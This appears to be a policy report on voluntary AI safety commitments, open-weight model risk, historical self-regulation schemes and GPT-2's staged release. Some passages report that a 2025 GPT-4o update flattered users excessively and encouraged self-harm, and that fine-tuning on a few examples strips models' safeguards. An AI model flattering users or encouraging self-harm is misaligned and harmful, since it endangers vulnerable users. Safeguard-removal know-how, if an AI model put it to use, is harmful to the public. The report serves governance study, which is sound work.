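# Voluntary commitments and open letters in AI: how they have worked, and what they mean for open-weight model safety

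## What counts as a voluntary commitment, and why public weights change it

A voluntary commitment in artificial intelligence (AI) is a company's public promise to do, or not do, something when no law requires it to. An open letter is a public statement that people or organisations sign to ask others to act, and the signatories may also make promises themselves. Companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and publish what they find. Researchers, employees and companies have signed letters asking for restraint, or for the freedom to publish. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, call such commitments central to the international governance of AI.

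A safety promise is easiest to understand when a company keeps its model on its own computers and can change or withdraw it at any time. Some developers instead publish the model as a file that anyone can download. They cannot take the file back, which changes what a promise can achieve.

### Weights, and who holds them

The AI model behind a chatbot consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. OpenAI published one such model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. Its roughly 117 billion weights fit on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

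An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Users of a closed model instead send requests to the developer's service, which the developer can monitor, change or switch off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, lists seven levels of access. They range from models that outsiders cannot use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to releases that include weights, training data and code with no restrictions on use.

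People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what the developers share. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves that term for models released with their training data and code, so that others can replicate and study them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the data recipe it requires.

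Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. Different groups can fine-tune the same model for different purposes, such as taking medical notes or no longer refusing dangerous requests.

Some safeguards, the measures that make misuse harder, are built into a model's weights, as when a developer trains the model to refuse help with a weapon. Others are part of the service around the model, such as filters that scan requests and answers, checks on who the customer is, and staff who look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Developers of leading closed models use both. A developer can supply filters with downloadable weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch them on.

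### Who promises what, and in which document

Six kinds of document recur in this field, and they bind different people to different things.

An open letter commits its signatories to something only if it contains a promise. In July 2026, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The technology companies that signed it asked American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models but made no commitments themselves.

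Joint principles are statements of good conduct that several governments or companies agree on. The G7 issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes these as soft law, meaning rules without legal force. Companies can choose to follow the code, and since February 2025 they have been able to publish reports on their own conduct under it.

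A pledge to a government names the companies that make it. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), for instance, commits the companies it names to test new models for misuse and to report on the models' abilities and limits. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The government had no penalty for companies that fell short.

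A company safety framework is a policy in which a company states what dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The policy binds the company that wrote it, but that company can rewrite it. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the model-evaluation organisation METR counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting a planned deployment, and all twelve provide for revision.

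A technical standard is a detailed specification, such as one for measuring a model's accuracy. It binds those who adopt it and gains legal weight when a statute relies on it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes this arrangement under the European Union's AI Act, where industry has a large part in writing the standards and codes of practice that turn general duties into concrete ones.

Licence terms bind the user instead of the developer. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, together with a usage policy. A developer can in principle sue over a breach, but it first has to find the breach and reach the person responsible. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users had adapted Meta's open-weight models, although the licence explicitly forbade military use.

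### Five questions to ask of any promise

Wang and colleagues list several ways in which a company can disappoint under a voluntary scheme. It can stay out. It can claim to take part and change nothing, or carry out some of the measures, or carry them all out in a way that no outsider can confirm. They recommend promises that are precise, aimed at the right companies and open to public verification. Their advice fits into five questions:

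1. Whom does the promise bind?
2. What exactly has the company promised?
3. What triggers the duty?
4. Who checks?
5. What does a breach cost?

Two invented sentences show how much the answers can differ.

| Question | "We will release responsibly" | "We will publish test results before releasing weights" |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The company | The company, but nobody who later modifies its model |
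| What has the company promised? | Nothing that an outsider could identify | A document with test results, though the company still chooses the tests |
| What triggers the duty? | Any release, presumably | The public release of weights |
| Who checks? | The company | Anyone who can compare two dates |
| What does a breach cost? | Nothing, since nobody can demonstrate one | Some reputation, and more only if a law or contract adds a penalty |

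The second sentence is a much better promise than the first, but it is narrower than it sounds. A company could publish alarming results, release the weights the same day, and still have kept its promise. To rule that out, the sentence would need a threshold, meaning a result at which the company will not release the weights. Companies that signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) agreed to set thresholds of this kind, and the text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed them.

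Real documents mix promises that outsiders can check with promises that are hard to check. In the 2023 White House text, the companies promise to publish reports on all significant new models within its scope, and a reader can verify whether they have. A few lines later they commit "generally" to "protecting children", and it would be hard for anyone to show that they had neglected this.

Whether a voluntary commitment covers an open-weight model can depend on its trigger, the condition a model must meet for the commitment to apply. Where the White House text of July 2023 mentioned particular models, it applied only to those more powerful overall than any then on the market. A strong open-weight model that trailed the best closed one by a few months would never have met that condition, however much harm it could do if misused. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House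 changed the comparison to each company's own best existing model, as Wang and colleagues record. The security commitment covered "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so a company could publish its weights without breaking it.

Most voluntary commitments are weak on checking and penalties. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that, under the leading developers' commitments, the companies define the risks, pick the criteria, judge their own performance and revise the terms when they like. A company may do all of that in good faith, but an outsider has no way to tell.

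### What changes when anyone can download the model

In April 2024 researchers at Microsoft released WizardLM 2, an open-weight language model, and withdrew it a few hours later because they had missed a test for toxic output that the company required before release. On 16 April the developers said they were completing the test quickly, in a post reproduced by FavTutor. By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again elsewhere, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft's staff noticed the breach almost at once and acted on it, but the model stayed in circulation. Toxic language is a fairly modest hazard, but the same thing would have happened with a more serious one.

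*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. After an update to the closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can delete a harmful model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats that as a significant barrier for casual abusers. But deletion does little against a determined person who already has a copy, and the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

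The developer also cannot see what users ask a downloaded copy, notice a pattern of abuse or close an account, so it cannot keep any promise to monitor misuse of those copies. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that attackers could fine-tune its open-weight models for harm, and that it would be unable to add protections or revoke access. Businesses that want the protections of OpenAI's own service have to rebuild them.

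That leaves the safeguards in the weights, which fine-tuning can easily remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. The paper is of particular interest because staff of Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, wrote it with the safety organisation Concordia AI. It also cites experiments on "unlearning", techniques meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in which researchers defeated leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data seems to last better.

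Most people lack the skill to do any of this, but a capable team can strip a model's safeguards once and upload the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and they note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The largest models need expensive hardware and expertise to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. A model like gpt-oss-120b offers less of that protection because it needs only one processor.

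A closed-model developer that breaks its word can often repair some of the damage by patching the model or restricting access. With public weights, the steps before release matter far more, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also stresses. Suppose a company promises to publish test results before it releases a model's weights. Outsiders can see that it has broken the promise only when the weights appear without the results, and by then the harm the promise was meant to prevent is already possible. An effective check therefore has to happen before release, and somebody with access to the unreleased model has to do it.

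The effect of one company's restraint also depends on what the others do. Suppose five developers can build a model with some dangerous ability and four keep theirs closed. If the fifth publishes its weights, anyone can get the ability, and the other four have only delayed its spread. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard to prevent this, so one company can release, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

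The length of the delay depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared general ability scores on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the level the best public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the gap in cyberattack and defence skill at about twice that. Both comparisons leave out models that companies have built but kept private, so the lag behind the leading laboratories may be longer. A few months can be useful if people use them to repair vulnerable systems, but they are a poor basis for a promise meant to hold indefinitely.

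Marginal risk is the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. It can reasonably be argued that a release matters little by this measure once similar models are public. OpenAI relied partly on this argument for gpt-oss, after finding that on most biological tests one or more existing open models came close to a version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI had deliberately fine-tuned for harm. The reasoning is sound for a single decision, but over many decisions risk can keep rising, because each release raises the baseline against which the next developer measures its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increments can add up to a substantial rise in total risk.

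### The case for open weights

Users and researchers value the same features that make recall impossible. Independent research is probably the clearest benefit. Some work on models' internal mechanisms requires the weights, and Casper and colleagues credit the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Access to the weights also lets outsiders help check a developer's promises, because they can rerun its tests instead of trusting the published results. But they usually cannot confirm what the model was trained on, because the developer keeps the training data private.

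The competition argument for open weights is that few organisations have the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train a leading model, but others can build on one whose weights are open. The signatories of the letter Microsoft published expect this to lower prices and spread the gains beyond a handful of providers. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, found in September 2026 that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price.

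Control matters most to users that a commercial service would not reach or could cut off. They can keep sensitive data on their own machines, work without an internet connection and adapt a model to a language that has no commercial market. Mozilla cites East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model small enough to run on a phone, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori.

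The security argument is harder to weigh because attackers can download the same models as defenders. Defenders can study an open-weight model, adapt it and run it inside their own networks, and the letter's signatories contend that defenders need tools comparable to those of their attackers. Tse and colleagues accept that open release can strengthen defence, but they say the net effect depends on whether defenders adapt faster than open models improve and reach attackers.

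The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues cite that judgement without the condition. The omission is unfortunate because their framework covers only models whose abilities in the risky domains approach or match the frontier.

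## What earlier industries' voluntary codes showed, 1974 to 2005

Scientists and companies made voluntary safety promises long before the AI industry did. Three schemes are especially useful for comparison: a pause in genetic engineering experiments that began in 1974, the inspection body that American nuclear utilities founded in 1979, and a chemical industry programme called Responsible Care, which reached the United States in 1989. The pause and the nuclear inspections have good reputations. Responsible Care has a mixed reputation and the best data of the three.

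### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. They mostly used *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, paused some of this work after a colleague warned that genes from a tumour virus might get into the bacteria and endanger laboratory staff, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

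In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science*. The eleven signatories promised to defer two types of experiment and asked scientists worldwide to do the same. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or other viruses. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research, to study the hazards and write guidelines. They acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated a danger and that the pause would delay or end some worthwhile work.

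Such a moratorium was unusual for scientists. Time's *Doomsday* found no precedent since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. Many biologists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that researchers universally observed the moratorium. The library is part of the NIH, which later administered the rules, so its favourable account deserves a little caution. The moratorium was also fairly easy to observe, because it covered a narrow set of experiments and a conference reconsidered it after seven months.

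About 150 scientists attended that conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the highest required air locks and showers on exit. Some experiments remained off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes and copying genes for toxins.

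The participants mainly emphasized biological barriers, meaning bacteria and DNA carriers too fragile to survive outside the laboratory. An escaped microbe, like published model weights, cannot be recalled, so it made sense to build the protection into the organism.

The Asilomar recommendations were a stopgap until national bodies wrote their own codes. The NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976, turning a promise among colleagues into a set of rules within two years of the letter. For riskier experiments, the guidelines required strains of which, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed various laws to control the research, but none passed. The NIH could still withhold money, and it funded the vast majority of projects.

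Experience over the next few years showed that the dangers were minimal, which limits what can be learned from the episode. Scientists never had to keep the promise for years against strong commercial pressure, and the containment rules were never tested on an organism as dangerous as the ones people had feared.

### Nuclear utilities and INPO

In 1979 a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to obeying stricter regulation. That December the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had a strong selfish reason, because the public and the regulator were likely to blame them all for an accident at any one utility. INPO's founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Rees's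 *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of INPO, judges its self-regulation a surprising success.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. By then INPO had about 400 staff and an annual budget of about $100 million. It inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, some borrowed from other utilities, spent two weeks on site and several more weeks preparing and writing up the findings. INPO then graded the site from 1 (the best) to 5.

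INPO did not publish the grades. Once a year its president took the chief executives of all 26 utilities into a private room and read out the grade of every site. An executive whose site received a 4 had to explain it to the others immediately. The industry's mutual insurer could also see the grades, and it charged lower premiums to sites with better grades. The insurer expected utilities to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever left INPO. If INPO found serious problems at a plant, it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which could close the plant.

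It is less clear how much INPO could do without the regulator. Its best-known success, at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, is a good test. INPO's president later described the history in a letter to the board of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, and Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf. INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of decline in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant the lowest grade, and INPO's president wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". In late 1986 they raised the grade slightly, to 4. The reactors kept running until 31 March 1987, when the NRC ordered them shut after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's investigators then heard allegations that almost every control room operator had at some point been asleep or inattentive.

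INPO found the trouble more than two years before the shutdown, but private pressure from peers did not fix it, and the plant operated for over a year after receiving the worst possible grade. The NRC recorded that even after the order, the company needed "considerable prodding" and did not provide a comprehensive response until April 1988. INPO did have influence at this stage. It convened a panel from other utilities that condemned the company's recovery plan, and its criticism contributed to several top executives losing their jobs. The NRC also fined the company, and confirmed that the fine was the largest ever for a utility.

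The nuclear industry's safety record improved greatly after INPO's founding, with fewer emergency shutdowns each year and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates compared with the 1980s. But no group of utilities stayed outside INPO for comparison, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. INPO would also be hard to copy. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* lists the small number of sites and owners as one difference between nuclear power and oil.

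### Responsible Care

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The accident damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that such codes appear in industries that the public and government distrust. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted the Responsible Care code in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

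Members accepted ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. The codes specified activities for companies to undertake but set no emissions levels. One code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could have met that requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but had never expelled anyone.

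King and Lenox tested whether members nevertheless improved faster than other chemical companies. From a federal register in which plants must report toxic emissions, they assembled data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, and they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. They counted a plant as improved if it did better on this comparison than in the year before.

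Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and then improved 0.045 points a year more slowly, on a scale where firms' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. That gap was statistically significant in the main analysis but not in a stricter one, which compared each firm with its own record. The stricter analysis had little usable data, because it could draw only on firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, and more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

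They also compared the years before and after the programme began. Non-members' yearly rate of emission cuts rose by about eleven percentage points after 1989, while members' rose by less than two. This difference was significant in the stricter analysis too. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, so a member could truthfully have reported large reductions while falling behind non-members. Judging a voluntary commitment by its signatories' progress alone can therefore mislead.

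The study explains only a small part of the variation in emissions, and members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported more carefully. But later work also found worse pollution among members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

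The same two economists found that Responsible Care did much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When the economists matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents prevented, which is still a real benefit. One possible reason for the contrast is that an explosion is obvious to everyone and expensive for the company, while slow progress in cutting emissions is neither. So it would be wrong to call Responsible Care a complete failure.

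The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) measured how an accident at one chemical company affected the share prices of others. Before Bhopal, the average accident cost the other companies about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care it cost them about 1.1%, and after the launch almost nothing. Non-members benefited as much as members. King and Lenox had already noticed the danger that a trade association worried about its reputation can work on public opinion instead of reducing pollution, whereas a fishing community that wants to save its fishery has to catch fewer fish.

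Membership may even have reduced outside scrutiny. *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018) reports that members received fewer planned inspections from the federal workplace safety agency than other chemical companies did. If inspectors treat a promise as a sign of good behaviour, they may do fewer of the checks that would show whether the company is keeping it.

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, required members to be certified by outside auditors from 2005. Two studies compared members with non-members before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and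 Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Neither result rules out a small benefit.

The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked companies' procedures rather than their emissions. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explained in an early draft of the emissions study that a company had to show that it had a management system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. It did not have to reach any particular level of emissions. Confirming that a company follows its own procedure is of limited use if the procedure requires little. The American Chemistry Council still runs the programme, and its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) says that nearly 1,200 plants undergo outside audits.

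### Why companies break promises that benefit them all

The usual explanation for why member chemical companies did not try harder is free riding. Each company benefits from the good reputation that others' efforts earn for the industry, whether or not it spends money on cleaner plants itself. King and Lenox add that dirty companies have a particular reason to join a scheme that cannot expel them, because membership makes them look like everyone else.

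The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented fisheries, forests and water supplies that their users had managed successfully. Her work changed the view, which many scholars had held for much of the twentieth century, that voluntary schemes of this kind were bound to collapse. According to Barnett and King's summary of her work, such arrangements could last when people could negotiate rules, see whether others followed them and enforce them.

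A simple model shows why it matters how quickly others notice a breach. Suppose several companies promise to maintain a costly safety measure. In each period, a company earns R if everyone keeps the promise, and T if it alone cheats. Once the others find out, they all abandon the measure and everyone earns P from then on. T is greater than R, and R is greater than P, so the companies earn more with the promise than without it, but each earns the most while it alone cheats.

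Let d be the weight a company puts on the next period's profit relative to this period's, and k the number of periods before the others discover the cheating. A company that keeps its promise earns R for ever, which is worth R/(1 − d) today. A cheat earns T for k periods and P afterwards, which is worth [T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k]/(1 − d). Keeping the promise pays at least as well if

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

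If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If the others discover cheating after one period, a company will keep its promise as long as d is at least 0.5. If discovery takes four periods, d must be at least 0.84. In both cases the company must care at least half as much about profits at the time of discovery as about profits now. A company that is running out of money, or that thinks the next few months will decide who wins the market, may not care that much about later profits.

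A penalty can make up for slow discovery, but it may have to be very large. If a company has d = 0.7 and discovery takes four periods, a fine of about 14.4 is needed to make honesty more profitable than cheating. That is nearly five times what the company earns in an honest period. If discovery takes two periods, a fine of about 0.3 is enough, so in this example finding cheats sooner helps far more than raising the fine.

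The model leaves out factors such as managers' consciences and honest disputes over whether a company has broken its word. It also assumes that other companies respond to cheating by abandoning their own commitments. Nuclear utilities avoided that outcome because INPO and the NRC could put pressure on a single company while the rest kept theirs.

How quickly people discover a broken promise about an open-weight model depends on what the company promised. If it publishes weights it had promised to withhold, everyone can see the breach that day, but if it promised thorough testing before release, it may be able to cut corners for a long time before anyone notices.

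Another problem is that a single release can be enough to spread a dangerous ability, in which case every developer must hold back. Suppose ten developers can each build a model with that ability, and each independently withholds the weights with probability 0.9. The chance that all ten do so is 0.9^10, or about 35%. For that chance to reach 90%, each developer would have to withhold the weights with a probability of about 0.99.

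This calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that developers decide independently, which is doubtful because they watch each other and face similar pressures. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance that all would hold back would be 90%. If restraint by nine made it more profitable for the tenth to publish, the chance could be lower than 35%.

The calculation also ignores the value of delay, which may be the main benefit of voluntary restraint here. If each of the ten developers has a 5% chance of publishing in any given month, the first release comes after about two and a half months on average. If that chance falls to 1%, the average wait is more than ten months. Someone still publishes eventually, but defenders have about four times as long to prepare.

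### Conditions to test against the AI record

The three schemes differed in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. But together with the theory, they suggest five conditions under which companies are more likely to keep their promises. The AI industry's commitments, beginning with those made to the White House in 2023, can be judged against these conditions.

1. There are few members. The heads of all 26 nuclear utilities could sit in one room and hear each other's grades, which would have been much harder with the chemical association's 130 to 160 firms. For open weights, the number that counts is how many developers can build a given model, including those that have promised nothing.

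2. The members share a reputation. This gives companies a reason to make a promise, but the chemical industry had that reason and its members still did not cut pollution faster than outsiders. It probably works best when the public will judge the industry by its results and not by its publicity.

3. Someone can see a breach quickly and is in a position to act. The public never saw INPO's grades, but rival executives and the insurer did, and the regulator heard about serious problems. Responsible Care's auditors visited plants without having any emissions limit to enforce.

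4. A breach costs the company that commits it. The NIH could withhold grants and the nuclear insurer could raise premiums. The chemical association never used its one serious penalty, expulsion.

5. There is a credible threat of law. INPO had a regulator behind it that could close a plant. The National Commission contrasts this with a voluntary programme of 2004, in which the American financial regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks. The regulator's chairman ended the programme four years later, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

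## Restraint in releasing language models, 2019 to 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to publish most of it. This was the first well-known case of an AI developer withholding weights for safety reasons. OpenAI had made no binding promise, but it hoped others would learn from its example, and several did for a few months.

### GPT-2's nine-month release

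GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Its largest version had 1.5 billion weights, about an eightieth as many as gpt-oss-120b. It could write several coherent paragraphs, but it usually needed a few tries and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. The company therefore released only a small version and withheld the larger ones, the training data, and the training code.

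OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It then released the larger versions in stages.

| Month in 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | A paper and code for generating text |
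| May | 355 million weights | Sample outputs from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million weights | A first report and a template agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion weights | A final report and a stronger detector |

Four outside groups studied the model during these months. Cornell University tested whether people believed news articles written by the model, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the model's text after fine-tuning.

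OpenAI kept a good deal of control over this work. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the agreement that partners signed. Partners had to report every four weeks and could not publish without written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing access over unflattering results.

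OpenAI's partners found that GPT-2 could be used for harm. Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and it produced propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's best detector recognised the largest version's text about 95% of the time, but the company had said in August that practical use would probably require at least 99.9%. OpenAI reported in November that people in Cornell's study gave the 774-million-parameter version's articles a credibility score of 6.72 out of 10 and the largest version's 6.91, so releasing the largest version seemed to add little risk.

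The case for full release rested mainly on the lack of evidence that anyone was misusing the smaller versions. OpenAI's staff monitored online forums and found some talk of misuse, mostly from people without the skill to carry it out. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted this talk, which had declined by mid-May. They found no large-scale misuse, but acknowledged that states and sophisticated criminals would be harder to observe. Because OpenAI was still withholding its largest version while it gathered this evidence, the lack of misuse could mean either that GPT-2 was fairly harmless or that holding it back had helped.

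### Students copy the model

In 2019, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model the same size as GPT-2. He planned to publish it but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His copy was also much worse than the original. In *Addendum*, a follow-up post, Leahy reported that it scored 109 on one test of word prediction, where GPT-2 scored 8.6 and lower is better.

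Two master's students at Brown University made the opposite choice that August, publishing the weights of a 1.5-billion-weight model about three months before OpenAI published its own. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how the students, who had never worked on language models before, trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. It performed about as well as OpenAI's model on most of their tests. They argued that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.

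That same month, OpenAI wrote that coordination was "difficult, but possible". More than five groups had told the company that they had replicated GPT-2, but none had yet published a full-sized version. Some laboratories were copying OpenAI's caution. The AI company Hugging Face decided against releasing a large model, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released GROVER in stages. But by November, other developers had published models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI completed its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a full staged release.

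OpenAI had little idea how many rivals it needed to persuade. Solaiman and colleagues write that, before announcing GPT-2, the company did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish similar models. Afterwards, it could learn little about how far others had got in copying it. Researchers usually keep work private until they publish it, which makes it hard to agree on restraint beforehand.

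### Needless caution, or useful practice

Many researchers disliked the staged release from the start. Critics called OpenAI's fears overblown or a publicity stunt, and one AI publication wrote an open letter urging the company to release the model, as Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* sided with the company, arguing that AI research could not keep progressing unless developers considered misuse.

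Clark, who had worked on the release, gave one of the more damaging assessments of it in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). He wrote that all the misuses OpenAI had predicted happened, but mostly with much better models released far later, and that they seemed less serious than the company had expected. He regretted that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to support its warnings, and suspected that the slow release had encouraged people to build copies to prove the company wrong. There is some support for this suspicion, since the Brown students wanted to show how easy it was to copy the model.

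In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI said that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then believed human-level AI would arrive in a sudden jump, which made it sensible to practise on weaker systems. Miles Brundage, who had been closely involved in the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected this account. According to Nolan, he said that no part of the decision depended on expecting a sudden jump, and that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned. He was more worried that the company now seemed to want overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold anything back.

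Clark is more convincing about GPT-2 itself, and Brundage about what a careful developer should have done in February 2019. OpenAI had a new kind of model and little evidence about misuse. A nine-month delay did fairly little harm, because researchers could use the smaller versions in the meantime. Some of the practices also lasted. OpenAI published a model card, a document describing a model's uses and limits, with GPT-2 and again with gpt-oss in 2025. It also fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful uses before releasing it, which resembled Middlebury's work on GPT-2. OpenAI might have adopted these practices anyway. But the false alarm gave sceptics an example to point to whenever a developer next said that a model was too dangerous to publish.

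### Paid access and the 2022 joint statement

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, reviewed prominent models from 2018 to 2022 and found that developers restricted access to language models more often after GPT-2's staged release. Models with fewer than six billion weights tended to be fairly open, while large companies usually kept their more powerful models closed. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering its newer models to software developers as a closed service, so it could charge for each request and watch for abuse. Companies had both safety and commercial reasons to restrict access, so the trend is weak evidence that they would have acted against their commercial interests for the sake of safety.

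By monitoring how people used its models, OpenAI learned things it could not have learned by publishing the weights. In an account of its first two years of offering monitored access, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

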